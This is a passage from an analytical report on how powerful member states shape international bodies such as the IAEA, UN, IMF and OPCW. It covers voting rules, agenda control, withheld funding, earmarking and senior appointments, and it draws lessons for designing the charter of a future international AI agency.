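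The agency's charter also needs a rule on whether a member can vote in its own case. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. This duty does not cover sanctions or the use of force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

A state can use a veto to get the outcome it wants if that outcome takes effect when no decision is made. Security Council Resolution 2231 of 2015, which lifted sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal, worked this way. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, the Council did not agree to keep the sanctions lifted, and the UN restored them in September,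 although Russia and China disputed that this was valid.

For each decision, an assessor has to ask what happens when the vote fails. Suppose an AI agency's board votes on whether companies may release their most capable models, and the strongest member has a veto. If a company can release its model unless the board objects, that member can block any objection to its own companies' models. If the company needs the board's approval first, the member can block any foreign rival's model, even though the threshold and the votes are the same.

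### The IAEA Board: equal votes and reserved seats

Each member of the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors has one vote and none has a veto, but states do not have equal access to seats. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of nuclear raw materials. It also designates the most advanced member from each of eight world regions that has no state among the ten. In practice, the Board designates 13 members, who serve one-year terms and can be designated again without limit. The General Conference, which includes all member states, elects the other 22 to two-year terms, with a set number from most regions. In September 2025 it elected eleven, including Belgium, Chile, Saudi Arabia and Togo, according to the IAEA (2025).

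Most decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, need a simple majority of the members present and voting. The budget needs two-thirds. Abstentions do not count as votes in either case. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The resolution would still have passed if the Statute had required a majority of all 35 members, which is 18 votes.

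When everyone votes, 18 votes make a majority. If each of the others is as likely to vote yes as no, any one member's vote decides the outcome about 14% of the time, or just under 2% of the time when the Board needs two-thirds, as it does for a budget. By this measure, the United States has the same voting power on the Board as Togo. Blocking a budget takes 12 members, so no single state comes close to a veto. The 13 designated members together have one vote more than they need to block a budget, but they include the United States, Russia and China, which seldom vote together.

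A designated seat still has value that no index measures. A state that is always on the Board knows the issues, has experienced diplomats in Vienna and never has to campaign for election. Elected members may leave just as they have learned the work. Developing countries have argued over who qualifies for designated seats since before the agency opened. A state must also belong to one of the regional groups to sit on the Board, and as of September 2026 twelve members belonged to none, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026).

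If an AI agency copied this clause, it would reserve seats for the states "most advanced" in AI. The United States and China would certainly qualify. The ranking of other states would depend on whether the agency counted chips, leading models, researchers or published work, and it could change within a year. The outgoing board would choose the states, so its members would have a say in whether they kept their own seats. A published measure would limit this influence, as long as someone other than the leading states collected the data.

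### What a count of swings leaves out

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, two political scientists who study the European Union, argued that power indices give "no analytic leverage" on how the EU makes decisions. Their main complaint is that the indices ignore members' preferences and count every coalition equally, even one that would never form, such as Iran and Israel voting together against everyone else. A member in the middle of the political range will usually be on the winning side and an isolated one will usually lose, however many votes each has.

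Leech replied that this criticism attacks a straw man. Power indices are tools for designing institutions, and they deliberately leave out preferences because a constitution has to work for members whose interests will change. His defence seems right for a draft AI charter, because nobody knows how governments will divide over inspection rules that don't exist yet, and today's alliances might change after the next election.

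The critics have the stronger argument once an agency is operating. In Leech's model of the IMF, a random division of the members reaches 85% of the votes about once in 80,000 times. In December 2023, however, governors with 92.86% of the voting power backed the quota increase (IMF 2023). Governments negotiate before they vote, so agreement is much more common than chance would suggest. Leech's figure shows how few of the possible divisions of members meet the threshold, but it doesn't predict how often the fund can act. To judge a working agency, an assessor also needs voting records and the members' stated positions.

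Agenda control is another gap. The IMF's Executive Board, which has 25 directors and usually meets several times a week, works largely from papers by the IMF's management and staff. Whoever writes the paper can decide which of several acceptable options the members vote on.

Suppose an AI agency has a board of five states with one vote each. The states want 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 inspections a year, and there are currently none. In an open debate with amendments, the board would tend to settle on 10, which the member in the middle wants. But if the staff can make a single proposal that members must accept or reject, a proposal of 1 would pass, because all five states prefer one inspection to none. A proposal of 19 would also pass, because the three states that want the most inspections prefer 19 to none. The drafter can therefore get any number from 1 to 19 without casting a vote. If the strongest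 member has a say in the drafting, it may not need votes either. The remedy is a rule that lets any member propose amendments and requires the board to vote on them.

GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) reports that the IMF scaled back its work on climate, gender and social issues under pressure from the Trump administration. The United States could not have achieved this with its 16% of the votes alone, because that share lets it veto some decisions but not pass any.

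Power indices also treat members as independent of each other, although states often vote in blocs, some of which the rules create. Most IMF members share a director who has to cast all their votes as a unit. In 1999 the Italian director cast 4.27% of the IMF's votes for a group of Mediterranean countries, and Italy alone had 3.3%. Italy therefore had more than half the votes within the group, as Canada, Brazil, India, Argentina and Switzerland did in theirs. If such a group decided by an internal majority vote, its smaller members would have no voting power. Leech mentions this but leaves it out of his calculations, because the groups can change and do not all decide in the same way.

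Informal blocs can make influence very unequal on a board where every member has one vote. On a 35-member board like the IAEA's, a single state's vote decides the outcome in about 14% of all possible combinations of votes. If that state could count on nine others to vote with it, and the remaining 25 voted independently, the ten would decide the outcome in about 96%. This figure is rough, because the 25 would not vote at random. The strongest member might use aid, security guarantees or access to its chips to hold such a bloc together. An assessor should therefore look for states that regularly change their vote when the strongest member changes its own, as well as states that agree with it.

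Many organisations rarely hold formal votes. IMF directors prefer to talk until they reach a consensus, partly to avoid open confrontation. Leech argues that the voting rules still matter, because everyone knows how a vote would go and bargains accordingly. This is plausible when the rules make the outcome clear. A director who knows that a proposal needs 85% of the vote has no reason to press it against American objections.

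Consensus can also give a state more power than its votes would. When an organisation insists on consensus, any member can hold up a decision, but a small state that does so alone risks losing aid or goodwill, while the strongest state risks little, even though each may have one vote. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2025, where the United States has no veto, Iran, Russia and China put forward a draft resolution and then withdrew it under American pressure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025). The members never voted on the draft, so the dispute does not appear in the voting record.

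## Tracing the money

A member that cannot win a vote on an agency's board may still be able to withhold the money the agency needs to carry out the board's decisions. How much power this gives the member depends mostly on its share of the agency's income and on how long the agency could manage without that money.

### What each kind of money buys

Assessed contributions pay for staff and core programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains, and the members decide together how to spend them. Members are legally obliged to pay, but nobody can force them to. At the IAEA, the only sanction is that a member more than two years behind loses its vote, John Carlson and John Tilemann write in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. A state responsible for a quarter of the budget could therefore owe nearly half a year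 of the agency's spending and still vote.

Withholding assessed dues mainly helps a member state stop things. It breaks a treaty obligation and leaves less money for all of the agency's work, including the work that member values. A voluntary contribution without conditions gives the donor less conspicuous influence, because the donor can lawfully stop giving at any time and the staff have to keep it satisfied from year to year. The board still decides how to spend that money. When a contribution is earmarked, the donor decides, so it can start new work without winning a vote.

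### Who pays the IAEA, the UN and the WHO

UN dues are based on national income, with reductions for debt and low income per head, and no member pays more than 22% of the total. The United States pays that maximum and China pays 20.004%, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Japan is third at about 7%.

The IAEA adapts the UN scale to its own membership but sets the top payer's base rate at 25%. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the draft for 2026, multiplies most other members' UN rates by about 0.962, which gives China a base rate of about 19.2%. Actual bills differ slightly because the IAEA divides the cost of safeguards by a separate formula. Carlson and Tilemann put the combined share of China and the top payer at 45%.

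The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, so it no longer has a share of its dues. US dues were $130 million in 2025 and would have been about $155.6 million in 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*. The WHO follows the UN scale, so China's share is about 20%. China resisted the increase in its dues.

| Organisation | United States | China |
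|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2025–27 | 22% | 20% |
| IAEA regular budget, 2026 (base rate) | 25% | about 19.2% |
| WHO assessed dues, 2026 | 22% until it left | about 20% |

An AI agency that copied these scales would get more than two-fifths of its assessed income from the two countries with the most advanced AI. Both have paid late, whether deliberately or not. In 2023 the IAEA was about €220 million short, and the United States and China owed it the most, according to The Japan Times (2023).

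### Earmarking

In their 2013 article *Trojan Multilateralism*, Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods described how donors to the WHO, the World Bank and newer health bodies such as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria increasingly preferred discretionary money to long-term core funding. Donors could aim discretionary money at narrow goals and monitor it closely, so a government could pursue its own priorities through an institution that looked multilateral. The WHO now gets less than 20% of its financing from assessed dues, according to WHO's *Assessed contributions*.

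The political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help determine who governs an organisation. Members have to settle the programme together if contributions are mandatory, but if donors may earmark their gifts, each gift becomes something like a contract between one donor and the secretariat, and the governing body has less to decide, whatever its voting rules. Her 2023 book *Transforming International Institutions* traces the UN's shift towards earmarked funding back to the 1960s, when officials and governments loosened rules against earmarking in development work. The changes looked minor, and their full effect came only decades later, once donors had moved much of their money into earmarked gifts.

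This historical evidence shows how control moved, but it doesn't measure how far the resulting programmes differed from what the members would have chosen. An earmark sometimes changes nothing. Suppose an AI agency spends $400 million a year, and its board wants to divide the money equally among standards, evaluation, verification and help for poorer countries. If one donor earmarks $100 million for evaluation, the board can divide its own $300 million equally among the other three areas and get the division it wanted. If the donor earmarks $300 million for evaluation and the board controls only $100 million, each of the other areas gets about $33 million.

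An assessor should compare the earmarked money for each job with what the board would have spent on it anyway. A charter could limit earmarked income to a fixed fraction of the regular budget and require the board to approve each large gift.

A strong member or group of members can also make an agency dependent on voluntary contributions by keeping its regular budget too small, even while paying its required dues in full. Carlson and Tilemann describe how the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large, mostly Western contributors, began pressing UN bodies in the 1980s not to increase their budgets. Some of the same governments then paid voluntarily for the IAEA work they considered vital. The agency's budget for 2026–27 has no nominal growth despite rising demand for its services, and IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* marks some activities as "unfunded" unless extra money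 arrives.

### The IAEA, 1982–83

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. At the agency's General Conference in September 1982, Israel's opponents tried to suspend its membership rights but fell short of the required two-thirds majority. They then moved to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority, and won by 41 votes to 39.

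The American delegation walked out, and the Reagan administration suspended US participation in the agency and withheld payments while it reviewed whether to remain a member. In December, Congress prohibited further payments until the IAEA's Board certified that Israel could participate fully. Hans Blix, the director general, gave that assurance in February 1983, and the United States resumed participation. The next General Conference accepted Israel's credentials.

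The United States got what it wanted in about five months, but the agency gave up little. The credentials vote applied to only one session, which had already ended. The American position was also arguably closer to the IAEA's Statute than the conference's vote was, since the credentials motion avoided the two-thirds rule. The episode is therefore a poor example of capture. It did show the other members what they could lose by excluding Israel, and Congress kept a similar condition in spending laws for decades.

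### UNESCO, 2011

US laws from 1990 and 1994 forbid funding for any UN agency that admits the Palestinians as a full member state. On 31 October 2011, the members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, voted to admit them by 107 to 14, with 52 abstentions. The Obama administration could not waive the laws and immediately cancelled a payment of about $60 million.

The United States had been paying 22% of UNESCO's budget. UNESCO had planned to spend $653 million in 2012 and 2013 but had only about $465 million, 29% less. Its director-general, Irina Bokova, froze recruitment and left posts empty. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and other members gave tens of millions of dollars to an emergency fund, but these donations covered well under half of the gap.

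Palestine kept its membership. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference in 2013 and left the organisation at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and promised to repay more than $600 million in arrears. The Trump administration has since decided to leave again at the end of 2026.

The outcome probably differed from 1982 mainly because the United States asked for more. Blix could meet the American condition with a statement, but UNESCO would have had to undo a member's admission. American officials also had no discretion to accept less. The cut may still have worked as a deterrent. UN officials warned that other agencies could lose American money in the same way, and the Palestinians did not press for full membership of the WHO or the IAEA in the following years. If fear of a cut helped to keep them out, that effect would not appear in budgets or voting records.

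### The arrears and departures of 2025–26

Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, more than 30 of them UN bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The United States stayed in the UN but paid nothing towards its regular budget in 2025, for the first time in many years, according to the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN.

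The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and said in late 2025 that it would lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. The UN Secretariat borrowed $250 million from a reserve to pay its staff in September 2025, then took money from a special account and from closed war crimes tribunals. José Navarro, a financial controller, describes these loans in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026). In January 2026 Guterres warned members of "imminent financial collapse", according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*.

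The UN abolished about 2,900 posts that month. Its 2026 regular budget is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before. Guterres had proposed a 15% cut, which some accounts report as the final figure. He also asked peacekeeping missions to cut spending by 15% and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel.

The United States resumed its payments to the UN in installments. It paid about $160 million in February, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Pays $160 Million of More than $4 Billion Owed to UN* (2026). In April the administration reportedly told other members that it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the UN changed its pension system and eliminated more senior posts, among other things. Dunyo's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026) reports that the State Department said in August that a further $725 million would depend on continued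 reforms and spending cuts. Washington paid that sum in September, along with $102 million for peacekeeping. By Navarro's account, it still owes about $4.2 billion.

A payer can therefore bargain over the same debt several times. It is harder to say how much of the UN's cutbacks the United States caused. The administration wanted a smaller UN focused on peace and security, and the American mission claims credit for saving $570 million in US assessments. But the UN had been short of cash since at least 2019, and any secretary-general facing unpaid bills on that scale would have had to cut something. The choice of cuts is better evidence of American influence than their size. More than 40 countries complained in December 2025 that human rights work was losing a disproportionate amount. That fits American priorities, although the General Assembly, where the United States has one vote, approved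 the budget.

Congress told the State Department to secure written agreements giving American auditors access to the finances of international organisations that the United States funds. By June 2026, no UN entity had signed one, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### When the money runs out

Suppose an AI agency spends $400 million a year, or $33.3 million a month. Its strongest member owes 25% of the annual total and withholds it from January. The other members pay their $300 million at the start of the year, and the agency has a reserve of one month's spending. It then has $333.3 million, which lasts ten months, until the end of October.

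Under the same assumptions, the agency lasts 12 × (1 − *s*) + *r* months, where *s* is the share withheld and *r* is the reserve in months of spending.

| Share withheld | No reserve | One month's reserve | Three months' reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | late November | late December | lasts the year |
| 22% | second week of October | second week of November | lasts the year |
| 25% | end of September | end of October | end of December |
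| 40% | first week of August | first week of September | first week of November |

To get through one year of withheld dues without cuts, the agency needs a reserve of 12 × *s* months of spending, where *s* is the withholding member's share of the budget. For a 25% payer, that is three months, or $100 million. If the member withholds for a second year and nobody has refilled the reserve, the money runs out at the end of September.

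Directors would presumably cut spending before then, and the later they start, the deeper the cuts must be. If they start in January, they have to cut the year's spending by a sixth. If they wait until July, they have to cut spending for the remaining months by a third, and if they wait until October, by two-thirds. Salaries are hard to reduce quickly. If staff cost $240 million and the agency can't lower that within the year, even starting in January would cut the money for everything else, such as travel, computing and inspection equipment, by more than 40%.

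Directors may well wait to act, because a late payment looks the same as a refusal for most of the year. The United States has usually paid its UN dues in the autumn since the 1980s. An agency that gets 25% of its budget from one member and holds one month's reserve might not learn whether that member would pay until about the time its funds ran out.

The assumption that every other member pays in January is optimistic. *UN seeks clarity on when US will pay dues, and how much* (Brunnstrom, 2026) reports that only 55 countries had paid their dues to the UN's regular budget for 2026 by the February deadline. If the other members of the AI agency paid half their dues in January and half in July, the agency would run out of cash in mid-June, recover in July and run out again at the end of October.

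The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate in The Hague for the treaty that bans them, is now in almost exactly this position. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that Sabrina Dallafior, its director-general, told members it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026. Its reserve of €8 million, about five weeks' spending, was gone. The formula above gives a date of about 5 November, and on the 20th Dallafior told staff that operations would pause in December.

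*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, in The Times of Israel, cites an outside expert who said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. That left €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the shortfall. The pause affects the destruction of chemical weapons that inspectors found in Syria after Bashar al-Assad fell. The late payment could have had this effect without anyone intending it.

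The UN made matters worse with a rule that an AI agency should not copy: it had to credit unspent money to its members, including those in arrears. When dues arrived too late to spend, the UN owed money back. Navarro quotes one estimate that the credits for 2026 came to nearly $300 million. The General Assembly approved a new method for handling the credits in the summer.

### Does the absent payer lose, and does anyone replace it?

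The best objection to treating money as control is that a funder loses its influence if it leaves. Events at UNESCO support this. Its members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, while the United States was not a member. American officials later argued for rejoining partly because China was shaping the agency's work on technology and education in their absence. The WHO's members likewise adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 after American negotiators had left the talks.

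But a state can withhold money without leaving. During the worst of the UN's cash crisis, the United States kept its veto in the Security Council and its vote in the General Assembly. In the late 1990s, when its arrears had put its Assembly vote at risk, Congress offered to pay in return for reforms, and the other members agreed to reduce the American share of the regular budget. A charter that takes away voting rights after six months of arrears instead of two years would penalize this tactic sooner, though it might also lead the strongest member to leave earlier.

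Other countries sometimes fill a gap. When the first Trump administration stopped funding UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in 2018, European and Gulf governments made up nearly all of that year's shortfall. At the WHO, members agreed in 2025 to raise their dues by 20% and China promised $500 million over five years, but the organisation still made its cuts. At the OPCW, Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November 2026, according to Sada El-Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب*. Both gifts were for specific purposes, so they could not cover the general shortfall.

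According to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in August 2026 that none of the UN's other leading contributors was offering to pay in America's place, and that many of them privately agree with American criticisms of the UN. Grossi was running for secretary-general and needed to avoid an American veto, so he had a reason to sound sympathetic, but the record mostly supports his point about money. The missing sums at the OPCW are trivial for a rich government, but each member would rather another one paid, and covering the debt might encourage the debtor not to pay.

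An AI agency would also lose any experts and equipment that its strongest member had lent, and the other members might be unable to replace those at any price. If they did replace the money, they could come to depend on a new top contributor. If the United States left an agency that used the IAEA's scale of dues, and the other members covered its 25% in proportion to their own dues, China's share would rise from about 19% to almost 26%, slightly more than the United States had paid.

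## Checking who holds the posts

A state that pays much of an agency's budget often expects its citizens to hold senior posts there. The director general's post matters most because its holder oversees inspections and reports. Treaties set out who may choose and dismiss the director general, but powerful members have often had more influence over these decisions than the treaties provide for.

### How organisations choose a head

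Under *Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. Any permanent member can veto the recommendation. In November 1996, 14 of the Council's 15 members voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt a second term, and the United States vetoed him. A few weeks later, the Council recommended Kofi Annan of Ghana after France dropped its objections to him. The United States could block a second term on its own, but it still needed the other four permanent members to accept a successor.

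By convention, no citizen of a permanent member of the UN Security Council becomes Secretary-General. The National's *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit* (2026) describes the custom as a guard against undue influence by a major power, and quotes Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group as saying that it does not bind the Council. An AI agency's founders could write such a rule into its charter.

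The contest to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general has been slow. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*. Rafael Grossi, who still heads the IAEA, had three permanent members against him. If an AI agency's charter limited its head to one long term and barred them from seeking other international posts during it, they would have less reason to court governments that can block a promotion.

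The World Trade Organization chooses its director-general by consensus, so any member can hold up the choice. In October 2020 most members favoured Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria, but the Trump administration preferred her South Korean rival. Third World Network, a development campaign group, notes that the United States dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden won the presidential election. The post stood empty for six months. Members did not agree on an acting head either, because Washington wanted the American among the four deputies to fill in. An AI agency's charter should therefore name the acting head. Otherwise a member that expects to like the acting head can gain by prolonging the deadlock.

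Custom has mattered more than the written rules in choosing the heads of the IMF and the World Bank. Each institution's executive board can choose its head by a simple majority of votes, and neither treaty reserves the post for any nationality. Yet every IMF managing director has been a European, and every World Bank president has been an American. The United States and the European countries together hold nearly half the votes at the IMF, so they need few allies to keep up the arrangement.

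The United States also influences who gets the European post. In 2000 the Clinton administration refused to accept Germany's candidate for the IMF, Caio Koch-Weser, and the Europeans put forward another German, Horst Köhler. By custom, Washington also picks the fund's second-ranking official. At the World Bank, the American nominee beat Okonjo-Iweala and José Antonio Ocampo of Colombia in 2012. Nobody stood against Donald Trump's nominee, David Malpass, in 2019, although Malpass was a long-time critic of multilateral lending (Arias, Carnegie and Clark 2026, *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy*).

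With a new AI agency, the assessor should look at who gets the first senior posts, including deputy posts, and whether any government treats a post as permanently its own.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year early, for a term ending in May 2005. In early 2002 the Bush administration asked him to resign and asked Brazil to recall him, and both refused. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, led the campaign to remove him. American officials accused Bustani of financial mismanagement, a confrontational style and initiatives beyond his mandate. The organisation did have a budget crisis, though late payments by members had contributed to it.

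Bustani gave a different explanation. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have allowed his inspectors to work there, and he believed Washington wanted him gone because inspections would weaken its case for war.

In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in the director-general, José Bustani. The motion got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, far short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members and reportedly warned that it might stop paying its dues, which made up 22% of the budget. On 22 April the members voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him.

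The dismissal passed because it needed two-thirds of the yes and no votes, and abstentions didn't count. The 48 votes in favor were 87% of the 55 that counted but slightly less than half of the 98 delegations that took part. If the convention had required two-thirds of all 145 members, the United States would have needed 97 votes, about twice as many as it got. Governments that wanted neither to vote for the dismissal nor to offend Washington could abstain, which made the dismissal easier.

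Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. According to the pleadings reproduced by Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, he argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason and that the conference had given in to political pressure. The OPCW replied that the tribunal could not review a political decision by its members.

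The ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani in July 2003. In *Judgment No. 2232*, the judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that this protection would mean nothing if members could end the term at will. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body. They set aside his dismissal and awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had by then held it for a year.

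Lawyers still disagree about the ruling. *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, observes that the head of an organisation is a political officer as well as an employee, and that the judges purported to overturn a decision by the OPCW's highest body. The ruling came too late to matter politically.

The Bustani case meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of deliberate and effective action because the United States openly campaigned for his dismissal and got it. But this was a single decision, and the other members could have defeated it. A lasting effect would have to come through later heads of the organization, who know how he lost his job. An AI agency's charter could reduce that risk by listing the grounds for dismissal, requiring an independent hearing first, and calculating the required majority from all members rather than only those voting.

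### Two elections at the IAEA

The United States tried to replace another director general three years later and failed. Mohamed ElBaradei, an Egyptian lawyer, had led the IAEA since 1997. In March 2003 he told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. When he sought a third term, the Bush administration objected, arguing that heads of UN bodies should serve no more than two terms. According to press reports, American intelligence also tapped his phone.

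The United States couldn't find anyone to run against ElBaradei. Alexander Downer, Australia's foreign minister, declined to run, and the deadline for nominations passed with ElBaradei as the only candidate. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had little interest in a change. In June 2005 ElBaradei met Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, and the United States dropped its opposition. The Board reappointed him by consensus a few days later.

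Timing probably explains part of the difference in outcomes, since the invasion of Iraq had turned up no banned weapons by the time the United States opposed ElBaradei. The procedures mattered too, because dismissing Bustani took only 48 votes and many abstentions, while replacing ElBaradei would have required a willing candidate and two-thirds of a board that already had a director general it found acceptable.

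His successor won a much closer contest. In March 2009 the Board had to choose between Yukiya Amano, Japan's ambassador to the agency, and Abdul Minty of South Africa. Most Western states backed Amano, and many developing countries backed Minty. Amano led in every ballot but did not reach two-thirds. The Board reopened nominations, three Europeans joined the race, and on 2 July Amano won in the last round with 23 votes to 11 and one abstention. Abstentions did not count, so 23 was the fewest votes that could give him two-thirds. If the abstaining state had voted against him, he would have needed 24.

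The US mission in Vienna was pleased with Yukiya Amano as the incoming head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A cable from before he took office described him as a director general "of all states, but in agreement with us", according to Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*. In October 2009, Geoffrey Pyatt, the American chargé d'affaires, reported what Amano had been telling the ambassador. Amano expected to have to give developing countries some of what they wanted, but on the big strategic questions, among them Iran and the choice of senior staff, he placed himself "solidly in the US court". The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, quotes the passage.

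WikiLeaks published the cables in late 2010. Amano declined to comment on them directly and called his work on Iran factual and objective, according to an Associated Press report on Fox News.

The cable is a diplomat's account of what Amano, as a candidate, told a powerful supporter, and the diplomat had strong reason to report success to Washington. It is better evidence than a foreign ministry's boast because it reports the words of the man who would run the agency, but it doesn't show what he did in office. His first report on Iran, in February 2010, raised the possibility that Tehran was working on a nuclear-armed missile. ElBaradei had been more cautious. Amano may have been doing Washington a favour, or he may have judged the same evidence differently.

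A better test is whether the agency's findings changed when American policy did. The Obama administration wanted the 2015 nuclear deal to work, and Amano reported that Iran was keeping to it. Trump called the deal a disaster and pulled out in May 2018, but the agency under Amano, who died in July 2019, kept reporting that Iran was within the limits for as long as it was. A director general who simply followed the White House would have changed his findings. This doesn't rule out that he helped Washington on smaller matters, such as appointments, that nobody outside the agency could have checked.

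### Article 100 and the people on loan

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments, and it commits each member state to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. Staff also take an oath. Samir Sanbar, a former assistant secretary-general, recalled in Global Issues' *UN Staff Advised to Keep Off Campaign for New Secretary-General* (2026) that he had sworn to act with only the UN's interests in view.

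An official who breaks the oath can be dismissed, but a government that breaks its half of the article faces no such penalty, and governments have broken it in various ways. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to, and the screening continued until a federal court found it unconstitutional in 1986. The Soviet Union let its citizens join the Secretariat only on secondment, meaning that the government lent them for a fixed period and expected them back. Anyone on such a contract knew that the government would decide on their next job. In 1985 a US Senate committee, hardly a neutral source, claimed that about a quarter of the 800 Soviet citizens at the UN were intelligence officers.

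Governments also lend experts free of charge, which appeals to an agency short of money. In the 1990s, more than a hundred military officers in the UN's peacekeeping department were paid by their own governments. Most came from rich countries, because poor ones couldn't afford to lend any. Developing states objected, and the General Assembly had the practice phased out by early 1999. The UN's first weapons inspectorate in Iraq also relied on borrowed specialists. After reports that American intelligence had used it as cover, the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were on the UN payroll. The IAEA still uses "cost-free experts", so an assessor should ask who selects such people, which files they can open and whether they may draft findings.

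China has shown how much power a home state can have even over the head of an international body. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister of public security, became president of Interpol, the police cooperation body, in November 2016. In late September 2018 he flew from France to China and disappeared, and his wife reported him missing. On 7 October the Chinese authorities announced that he was under investigation. Interpol received his resignation the same day and accepted it without hearing from him in person, and a vice-president from South Korea took over. In January 2020 a Chinese court sentenced Meng to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery.

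Interpol's president chairs its executive committee, while a secretary general runs the daily work, so the arrest didn't paralyse the organisation. There is also no good evidence that China detained him to change Interpol's policy. But any official of an AI agency who eventually has to return to their home country, or whose family lives there, is exposed to the same pressure. An oath would do little to protect them, though long contracts, agency pensions, and a right to stay in the host country after leaving the job would all help.

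### What a count of passports can show

Governments compete for posts because they believe that nationality matters, and scholars have used the results to measure power. The economists Paul Novosad and Eric Werker identified the nationalities of the people in about 80 of the most senior UN Secretariat posts each year from 1947 to 2007, then divided each country's share of the posts by its share of the world's population. By this measure, the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had 0.1% of the population and 4.3% of the posts, while China averaged about 1% of the posts.

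Americans held over 30% of senior posts in the UN's early years, and their share fell until around 1980. Other rich democracies gained most of the share that Americans lost. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together went from 41% of senior posts in 1965 to 45% in 2005, although their share of the world's population fell from 18% to 13%. Novosad and Werker weighted each post by how closely its holder's country voted with the United States in the General Assembly. By this measure, the Secretariat remained closer to American views than the world as a whole was, but American influence had declined because old US allies voted with the United States less often.

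Their statistical model linked representation most reliably to a country's number of embassies. When a country's share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point, its share of senior posts tended to rise by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Governments seem to win these posts partly through diplomatic effort.

Some posts hardly rotate. France has held on to the UN's peacekeeping department, the United States to political affairs, Russia to counter-terrorism and Britain to humanitarian affairs, according to IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024). The Security Council's five permanent members make up less than 3% of the UN's membership but got over 20% of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN*.

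The trend in lower posts has been less favourable to powerful states. Parizek's study of 35 UN bodies from 1997 to 2015, *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, found that staff had become more representative, mainly at the expense of powerful countries. According to The Loop, a political science blog, the number of Americans among the IMF's professional staff fell from 477 in 2004 to 366 in 2015, while the number of Chinese rose from 43 to 99.

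When a country's citizen holds a top job at an agency, the agency seems to employ more people from that country. In data on 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022, a country whose citizen was head or deputy head of an agency saw the number of its citizens on the professional staff there grow about 4% a year faster than it otherwise would have, or about a fifth more staff after five years. The number of locally hired support staff did not increase, so a growing office is less likely to explain the effect.

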